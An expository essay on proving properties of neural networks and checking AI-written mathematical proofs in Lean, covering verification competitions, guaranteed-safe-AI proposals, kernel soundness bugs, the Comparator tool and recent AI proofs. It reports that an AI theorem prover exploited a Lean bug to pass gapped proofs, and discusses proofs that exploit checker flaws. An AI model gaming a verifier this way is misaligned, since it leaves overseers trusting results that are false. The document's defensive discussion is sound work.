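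The 2026 competition included networks of up to 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Inclusion means only that tools could attempt to verify them. The largest was an image classifier called VGG-16. Its 18 problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole picture. Leading language models are at least a thousand times larger.

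Some properties go well beyond robustness. One is that a drone's controller returns the drone to a stable state from anywhere in a given region. Another is that a network's settings for a power grid break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance. A third is that a larger database query never gets a smaller estimate. A new file format for 2026 can also express properties that relate several networks to one another.

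Even a successful run does not produce a full certificate, because most of these tools return a verdict without a proof that others can check. In 2025, three of the seven tools gave some answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The organisers also found that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They hope eventually to require checkable proofs, which would be even more useful now that AI systems write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

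### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Robustness around one photograph says nothing about how many photographs a network labels correctly. A claim about capability needs a bound on the expected score G:

G ≥ b

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved bounds of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

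Each proof combines a calculation with a general theorem that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design. Running the calculation on a particular model's weights gives b, a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof runs the model on all of them. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task, an approach called *mechanistic interpretability*. The models pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to most. Knowing this allows a proof to skip most of the work:

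| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs in the main comparison | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Short proof with a crude error bound | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The 95.3 per cent proof uses a mathematical property of these models. For example, the model must answer 50 on the input 10, 50, 30, 20 if it answers 50 on every rearranged input that ends in 20, includes 50 and uses only one of 10 and 30.

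The shorter proofs assume the worst case for some parts of the model instead of calculating them exactly, so the proved accuracy falls far below the true accuracy. The losses compound when a proof combines several such assumptions. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors fail to add up, which would be a serious obstacle to proofs about larger models.

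*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs mainly to grade explanations of how a model works, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound with less computation.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had funded their project, has since taken this approach. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks an approximate probability distribution through the network, layer by layer, whereas a verifier would track hard limits.

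Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ of the two-neuron network are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum then follows a bell curve with variance 2, and the average of max(0, x₁ + x₂) is √2/√(2π), or about 0.56. The average of h₂ is the same, so the average output is about 1.13, which we can calculate without running the network. In deeper networks the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method keeps track of corrections.

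For networks with random weights and n neurons in each layer, Wu and colleagues prove that their method can be about n times faster than sampling when the required accuracy is high. In experiments on networks with four layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage grew as the estimated events became rarer, which would be useful for finding failures that testing almost never reveals.

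The theorem covers the average error over many random networks, so an estimate for a particular network could be badly wrong without any warning. Trained networks, whose weights are far from random, remain an open problem. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs and the scoring. Wu and colleagues say such a description exists for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments.

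### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend proofs from networks to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes an approach with three parts. A *world model* predicts the consequences of an AI system's actions, a *safety specification* defines which consequences are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

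Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued in *Provably safe systems* that such proofs could control even an AI system much cleverer than people. Finding a proof may require searching an enormous number of possibilities, but checking one is easy. One checker that handles essentially all of mainstream mathematics is 300 lines long, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. However clever a system is, it "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", so people can accept a proof from a system they do not trust.

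Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want programs to come with proofs that they meet a specification, and hardware that runs only programs with such proofs. They give the example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. They expect the programs generally not to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached.

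The argument about checking is sound, and AI systems have since become very good at finding formal proofs. But a checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the specification and the world model. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the proposal just moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, develops this objection using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the rover's software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. One analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

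Dickson argues that nobody has an adequate world model for the most serious threats from AI. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that work only when given a proof of safety. Dickson replies that to prove a new virus is harmless, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

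Specifications are a problem too. Dickson doubts that anybody could define misinformation precisely, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. The model would also need accurate data about its starting point, such as the state of a particular body, which mostly don't exist. Even with a valid proof, someone would still have to inspect the machine to confirm that it is the one the proof describes.

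Omohundro replied in the discussion below the post that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. They also do not always need to simulate a system. Conservation of energy, for instance, limits how far a weight on a spring can swing. When asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said that he aimed to secure infrastructure against attacks by AI. The objections have less force against this much narrower aim.

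Another commenter, who supports proof-carrying code, thought that harmlessness would be hard to prove even for software. A program can come with a proof that it does what its author wants, but it is much harder to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, because the specification would have to describe every way of causing harm.

Another reply was that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the actual proposal, which was for a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This seems right, and specifying such a machine is feasible. But the specification replaces "harmless" with a list, and the proof does not protect against pathogens missing from the list.

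### Which claims about capability have a specification

General capability has the same problem. To prove that G is at least 0.8, we would have to write the tasks, their weights and the marking rule in formal language. Gross and colleagues showed that this is possible for finding the largest of four numbers, and their kind of theorem would allow any other precise scoring rule. But "does well on tasks that nobody has listed" specifies neither a set of inputs nor a rule for marking the outputs. Adding tasks to a list does not help, because the claim is about the tasks that are not on it.

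Legg and Hutter get around this by defining the tasks with a general rule. Their formula is a specification, but it weights environments by how simple they are, not by what people want done.

Another way to specify correct output is to have a second network check it. In one problem set from the verification competition, a network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A proof shows only that the two networks agree, so if the second estimates distances wrongly, the pictures may be wrong too. Using an AI grader to specify "a good legal opinion" would have the same weakness.

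Narrower claims can have exact specifications when mathematics or the rules of a game determine what counts as success:

- The system correctly adds any two numbers of up to 100 digits.
- It never loses a chess endgame with five pieces from a winning position.
- It lands a simulated aircraft within stated limits from at least 99 per cent of a given range of starting points.
- It finds the prime factors of at least 95 per cent of ten-digit numbers within a minute.

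Each claim would also have to state limits on computing and tools. Proving any of them about a large language model is far beyond current methods, which have produced accuracy bounds only for very small networks. For factorising, though, nobody needs a proof about the network, because anyone can check each answer directly.

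## Machine-checked proofs of a system's answers

Few answers to hard problems are as easy to check as a factorisation. To confirm a long mathematical argument, a reader usually has to follow it, unless the author wrote it in a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks the steps automatically. AI systems now write millions of lines of Lean proofs.

### One theorem in Lean

The earlier proof that two even numbers add up to an even number takes three lines in Lean:

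```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, n = 2 * m
theorem even_add (j k : Nat) : IsEven (2 * j + 2 * k) :=
  ⟨j + k, by rw [Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) as even if n = 2m for some natural number m. The second line states the theorem that 2j + 2k is even for all natural numbers j and k. The third line proves it by giving j + k as the value of m, along with a proof that 2j + 2k equals 2(j + k). That proof uses the instruction `rw` to rewrite the equation with `Nat.mul_add`, a law of arithmetic already proved in Lean's library.

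Instructions like `rw` are *tactics*, small programs that help to build proofs. Some are very complicated, but nobody has to trust them. Each tactic must produce a *proof term*, which spells out the proof in a minimal core language, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the result, as Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* explains. (Lean FRO is the non-profit that develops Lean.) Leaving out some bookkeeping, the proof term here is:

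```
Exists.intro (j + k) (Eq.symm (Nat.mul_add 2 j k))
```

The kernel then checks the term against the statement. Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 7 is `Nat`, and the type of a proof is the statement that it proves. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the theorem, a procedure that ammkrn describes in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernels. In this case:

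1. `Nat.mul_add 2 j k` is a proof that 2(j + k) = 2j + 2k.
2. `Eq.symm` swaps the two sides, which gives 2j + 2k = 2(j + k).
3. `Exists.intro` turns an example into a proof that an example exists, so the whole term proves that there is an m such that 2j + 2k = 2m.
4. The kernel replaces `IsEven` in the theorem with its definition, gets the same statement and accepts the proof.

If the proof had used j + k + 1, the two statements would have differed and the kernel would have rejected it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a similar example in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), where the kernel rejects a proof that 3 is odd because the proof uses 2 as the number m for which 3 = 2m + 1.

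Most proofs use earlier theorems, which use still earlier ones, and the chain ends in axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard, and an ordinary proof should need no others. If somebody left a gap anywhere in the chain, the list includes a special axiom that marks it.

### Whether the statement is the right one

A formal statement can differ from what its author meant, as the specification of the sorting program did. If the first line of the example defined n as even when n = m for some m, every number would be even. The theorem would look the same but be easy to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Someone could even redefine the natural numbers so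 that a trivial theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Honest authors make subtler mistakes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and an author who forgets this may state something different from what they meant. An impossible condition is worse. If we add the condition j < 0 to the example, Lean will accept a proof that 2j + 2k is odd, because no natural number is below zero and so the theorem covers no cases.

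A valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), but checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Its proof runs to hundreds of pages, but if Lean checks the proof, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement matches that one sentence.

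Machine checking saves a reviewer less work when a statement uses specialised definitions, because the reviewer has to check those too. Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* started a discussion among Lean users in December 2025 about proofs by AI systems and amateurs. One participant, Timothy Chow, distinguished famous conjectures from obscure lemmas in new papers. Experts can agree on one formal version of a famous conjecture, and Lean's library already includes checked statements of several. But the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean lemma matches the one in the paper. Another participant, Boris Alexeev, considered wrong formal statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

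Even when a proof of a famous problem passes machine checking, mathematicians can disagree about whether it answers the original question. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had written, and it passed. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, mathematicians were still debating whether the theorem answered the original question, which no kernel can settle.

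### Proofs from an untrusted author

Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs whose author might be trying to mislead, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Developers often train AI systems to prove theorems by rewarding each proof that Lean accepts, which also rewards proofs that pass only because of a bug. In 2025 a Lean user noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI theorem prover, were invalid. According to a summary in Rute's discussion, an old version of Lean could leave a gap in a proof without warning, and the system exploited this. Listing the axioms each proof relied on would have revealed the gap.

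A file containing a proof can also include code that changes Lean's notation or definitions, so it can make one statement look like another. A tool called Comparator guards against this by keeping the statement and the proof apart. A person writes the statement in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank, and the AI system supplies a second file with the proof filled in. Comparator builds the second file in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what its code can do to the rest of the computer. If Comparator accepts the proof, then, according to Lean FRO's *Comparator*, the following are guaranteed:

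- The proof is of the same statement as the one in the trusted file.
- It uses only the permitted axioms.
- The kernel accepts it.

The reviewer therefore only has to read the trusted file. These guarantees assume that the sandbox and the kernel work correctly.

Some tasks ask for an answer as well as a proof. De Moura's example asks for a number greater than 37, and the submitted solution is 38. Comparator cannot fully judge such tasks. A system asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. That is like answering "What is 17 times 23?" with "17 times 23". Lean FRO therefore advises that another verifier, possibly a person, always check such answers.

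Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions in November 2026 to ask about any proof verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports them, and they amount to the following:

1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

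Comparator helps with the second and third, and people must answer the first.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

Buzzard's fourth question had become pressing that summer. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

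On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement from which any other follows, and reported a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to the post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of definition. Lean's ordinary front end performs that check, so the bug affected only code that bypassed it. Lean's logic was sound, and the mistake was in its implementation. But Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the fix, warns that a proof could exploit the bug even under Comparator.

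The usual defence against such mistakes is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people. A public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, hosts them, and Lean FRO (2026) points out that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. The main alternative to the official kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. However, a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz disproof. It performed the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but the disproof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. The project had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the disproof.

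A second kernel therefore protects better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. An honest proof is very unlikely to hit a bug in both kernels at the same point, but an attacker who knows of one bug in each can build a single proof that exploits both. The second kernel forces the attacker to find a second bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. Kernels can also share mistakes. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had carried over that part of the design.

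AI systems are also finding such bugs for people who want to fix them. On 22 July, Lean FRO fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That bug did not get past Comparator. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the August release, lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past Comparator unless it also used an external kernel such as nanoda. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

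A kernel bug does less lasting damage than an error in an ordinary proof, because anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel.

### A flaw outside the kernel

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits produced a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, which Lean's editor marked in blue as it would any verified theorem. The company had found the flaw that allowed this while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review method, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

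Lean can calculate a result by applying the logical definitions step by step, which is slow but stays within the kernel's rules, or by running compiled code, which is much faster. The two methods gave different results for one low-level text-handling function on an extreme input. The false proof combined these results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most dangerous part, a memory fault, about three hours after the report, and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

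The kernel had worked correctly. A proof that uses compiled code depends on an additional axiom, in effect that the compiler's answer is right, and the false theorem's list of axioms included it. Anyone who checked that list could see that the proof required trust in the compiler, which the blue marks did not show.

### The falling cost of formal proofs

Until recently, few people would have needed these defences, because a formal proof of a major theorem took years to write. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that it was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, according to Xataka. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, which finished in 2014. Hales (2026) recalls in *What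 mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

AI systems now do most of this work by reading an ordinary paper and writing the formal proof, which researchers call *autoformalisation*. In September 2025, a system from the company Math Inc. still needed people to guide it whenever it got stuck on the prime number theorem. A year later, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard had been running a five-year project to formalise the same theorem. De Moura told Superinteressante that in April Buzzard had laughed when someone asked whether AI would help.

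At the pace of the Kepler project, 13 million lines would have taken about 520 work-years. That comparison overstates the AI system's advantage, because the number of lines is a poor measure of how much mathematics a proof contains. When Math Inc. formalised a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, its system produced about 500,000 lines, which later pruning cut to about 200,000. Even so, OpenAI verified its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean in 17 hours, and Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

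As proofs become easier to produce, reviewing statements becomes a larger share of the work. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Fermat's Last Theorem has one statement to check, but the Stacks Project has 7,654 pages of theorems and definitions that depend on one another. A mistranslated definition near the beginning could change the meaning of every result that uses it, and the proofs of those results could still pass Lean's checks.

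### Verified software

A programmer can use Lean to prove that a program meets a specification. De Moura told Superinteressante that this used to cost about ten times as much as writing the program, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. He describes a recent example in which AI made the proof much cheaper. A general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean. It then proved that, for any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original.

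The theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller. A compressor that returned its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same, would meet the specification. The theorem also doesn't cover time and memory limits or damaged files, which the compressor did not produce. The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence about its other behaviour but not a proof.

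The proof is about the program as a mathematical object. To conclude that the running program behaves the same way, people must also trust the compiler and the hardware, as ammkrn explains. A researcher who looked for bugs in one program verified in Lean found two, both outside the proved code. The first allowed a denial-of-service attack, which the specification had not ruled out. The second was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

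AI systems have begun to write specifications as well as proofs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system of agents that studies a codebase, writes specifications for it and proves theorems in Lean with almost no human work. Across three real codebases, it produced over 1,200 checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of its usefulness than the number of theorems, because engineers can confirm them on the software itself. A system that chooses its own specifications can make its proofs easier by choosing weaker ones, and Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is important.

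Reviewers can test a specification by trying to satisfy it with an obviously useless program, like the compressor that does nothing. If they succeed, the specification needs another condition. This test can show that a specification is too weak but never that it is complete, since it may lack a requirement that nobody has thought of. Some specifications are short enough for people to judge with confidence. Cook suggests proving that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) can never create a liability above a certain amount, a single number that its owner can understand.

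### From one checked answer to a capability

A checked proof certifies one answer, so it shows little about the system that produced it. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, certifies the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s. The claim that an AI system can formalise such a proof in 11 days is about the system, and it depends on things the kernel does not check: how much computing the system used, how much people helped and how often it fails on similar tasks.

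Lean Eval, a benchmark of formal mathematics, counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the proof, according to Lean FRO's *Lean Eval*, so wrong answers should almost never score. But once a participant has solved a problem, the record stays even if a later submission from the same participant fails, as Lean FRO's *lean-eval-leaderboard* explains. A system that solves a problem in only 1 per cent of attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, and would then have the same record on that problem as a system that succeeds every time.

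To measure a success rate with the same tools, an evaluator could draw 1,000 formal statements at random from a stated distribution, give the system a fixed budget for each and count the proofs that Comparator accepts. This would estimate the expected score G for that distribution without anyone marking the answers, but someone would still have to choose the distribution and check the 1,000 statements.

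The distribution could include only tasks that somebody can state formally. The range of such tasks is growing in mathematics, where de Moura estimates that Lean's library needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover all of modern research. Many other jobs can be stated formally only in part. When the agent reconciles a month's invoices, a program can prove that the totals add up, but nobody has formally defined a genuine receipt or a tactful email to a supplier who has charged twice.

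## Mathematical results that people cannot read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The next day the communities around Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read it.

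The hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting the primes below x is less than √x × ln(x) / (8π) for every x of at least 2,657. At a million this allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is 130. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in another form, as a claim about where a function called zeta equals zero.

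### How mathematicians checked the proof

Reviewers had to check that the theorem correctly stated the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof contained no hidden assumptions and that every step was valid. The first check was easier than usual because Mathlib already included a statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

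Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran it through several independently written checkers. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its limit on computing steps in five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised it.

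After the kernel bugs of that summer, reviewers also had to consider that the proof might exploit a flaw in a checker, so they worked from an inert export, which kept the checkers away from any malicious code in the original files. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to the communities' joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have to trust the compilers and hardware that run these programs. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the theorem would be unproved only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once.

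Even before the certification, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The referees of the Kepler conjecture needed four years to reach similar confidence. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge acknowledged he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

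### Whether the length belonged to the theorem

Alpöge's note described a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but he later said this was a joke and apologised. The code was real, though he acknowledged that much of it was unnecessary, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Volunteers tried to shorten the code by automatically deleting everything the final theorem did not use. This removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest consisted of tools the argument needed, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked.

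On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two versions of the proof, rewritten with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000 and is meant to be short. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Sernau replaced definitions with their full contents to get one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old boundaries between files, and then restructured it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran independent checks on the short version and found no errors.

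The theorem therefore needed less than 1 per cent of the length of the first proof that Alpöge and Claude found. Even 76,000 lines may be more than it needs. One outsider, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription, reported having covered about 70 per cent of the proof in 35,000 lines by the time Sernau's version appeared. These counts exclude Mathlib, on which every version relies. The original proof was about seven times as long as Mathlib.

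### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, because no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could find out whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. It could then find out whether "program M halts" was provable, and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

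In 1936 Kurt Gödel showed that the length also depends on the axioms. Consider this statement about a formal system S:

"This statement has no proof in S shorter than 10^100 symbols."

A formal system S that includes basic arithmetic can express the statement "This statement has no proof in S with fewer than 10^100 symbols." If S had a proof that short, the statement would be false, and S could also prove it false by checking that proof, so S would contradict itself. So if S is consistent, the statement is true and every proof of it in S has at least 10^100 symbols. A proof does exist, because a check that none of the shorter strings is a proof can be written out in S. But if we add the axiom that S is consistent, this argument becomes a proof of about a page.

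Gödel's theorem is that some statements have much shorter proofs in a stronger system than in a weaker one. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement has a proof of length k in the stronger system but none shorter than f(k) in the weaker one.

An AI system might therefore prove a theorem that has no proof a person could read. The Riemann hypothesis is not known to be such a theorem. A computer could in principle find its shortest Lean proof by trying every text shorter than the current proof, but there are far too many to try. Sernau's rewriting showed that the first proof was longer than necessary, and nobody knows how much shorter it will get.

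### Turning the proof into text

A shorter proof is not always easier to follow, and the version written for readers is four times as long as the compact one. When Sernau published the two versions, no mathematician had read either in full. Леви reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that several groups are now trying to write the argument as ordinary mathematics, including a project that researchers launched on the blog of Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles.

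Rubinstein had published a 265-page account of the ideas by 22 November, with help from three AI systems. It is still incomplete. He breaks the basic argument into 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. Among whole numbers, for example, only zero is both divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000. Two other accounts have 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on them, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

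The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one of them invalidated a construction that the other two used. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it may understate the number of flawed manuscripts because it depends on how much people have checked.

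The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's repository listed Lean proofs for 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42 per cent. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives a figure of 162 papers. OpenAI may have added proofs after the release, or the two figures may count different things. Either way, most of the results had no formal proof.

A Lean proof certifies only the statement it proves, which may not be a paper's main claim. One group of OpenAI's results concerns Calderón's problem, which asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of an object determine the conductivity inside. OpenAI's Lean proof in that group shows that the answer can be no for some very irregular materials. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) points out that this proof does not cover the positive result for smooth materials whose conductivity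 varies with direction.

Outside checking has been piecemeal. Several mathematicians wrote their own Lean proofs of particular results, and a project called MathVet compared formal statements with the manuscripts. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) were still appealing for reviewers in *oai-math-revised* and asking volunteers to rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they described as hard to understand and incompletely cited. Even if each manuscript took only a week, one expert would need about 14 years to check the whole release.

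In August, *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) announced a public registry for Lean proofs, partly to help non-experts who struggle to check them.

### The First Proof experiment

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published a challenge called First Proof. It consisted of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not made public. Teams at OpenAI, Google and elsewhere submitted AI solutions, which experts had to check.

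Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who helped to assess the attempts, estimated that together they solved between six and eight of the ten problems. But they also included what he called "an enormous amount of garbage", some of it with a claimed Lean proof. Only one solution had a credible formal proof, and a person had directed the work on it. OpenAI did not know which of its own solutions were correct, according to Litt's account in Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*. Even correct solutions were hard to check, because their main ideas were often unclear.

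Nine months later, the same kind of company could release a much harder proof and have outsiders confirm it in a day. The formal check explains why nobody had to ask experts whether this answer was garbage, though the models had also improved a great deal.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. They said formal proofs about programs were long, mechanical and unreadable, so they would never go through that process and would not deserve the same trust. In November 2026 DeMillo and Lipton applied this argument to OpenAI's release, which they called "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They made three objections, about specification, regress and utility.

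One objection about specification is that someone has to check the definitions. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler argued that every solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubic hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula applies to. An AI system that writes its own definitions could make a similar mistake and then give a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

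No program can fully check that a formal statement matches an informal question, because it would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calls this the grounding regress, and it stops only when a person judges what a formal statement means. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to make that judgement once, about a famous statement that was already in Mathlib. OpenAI's release requires hundreds of judgements about less familiar statements, so the objection is much stronger there.

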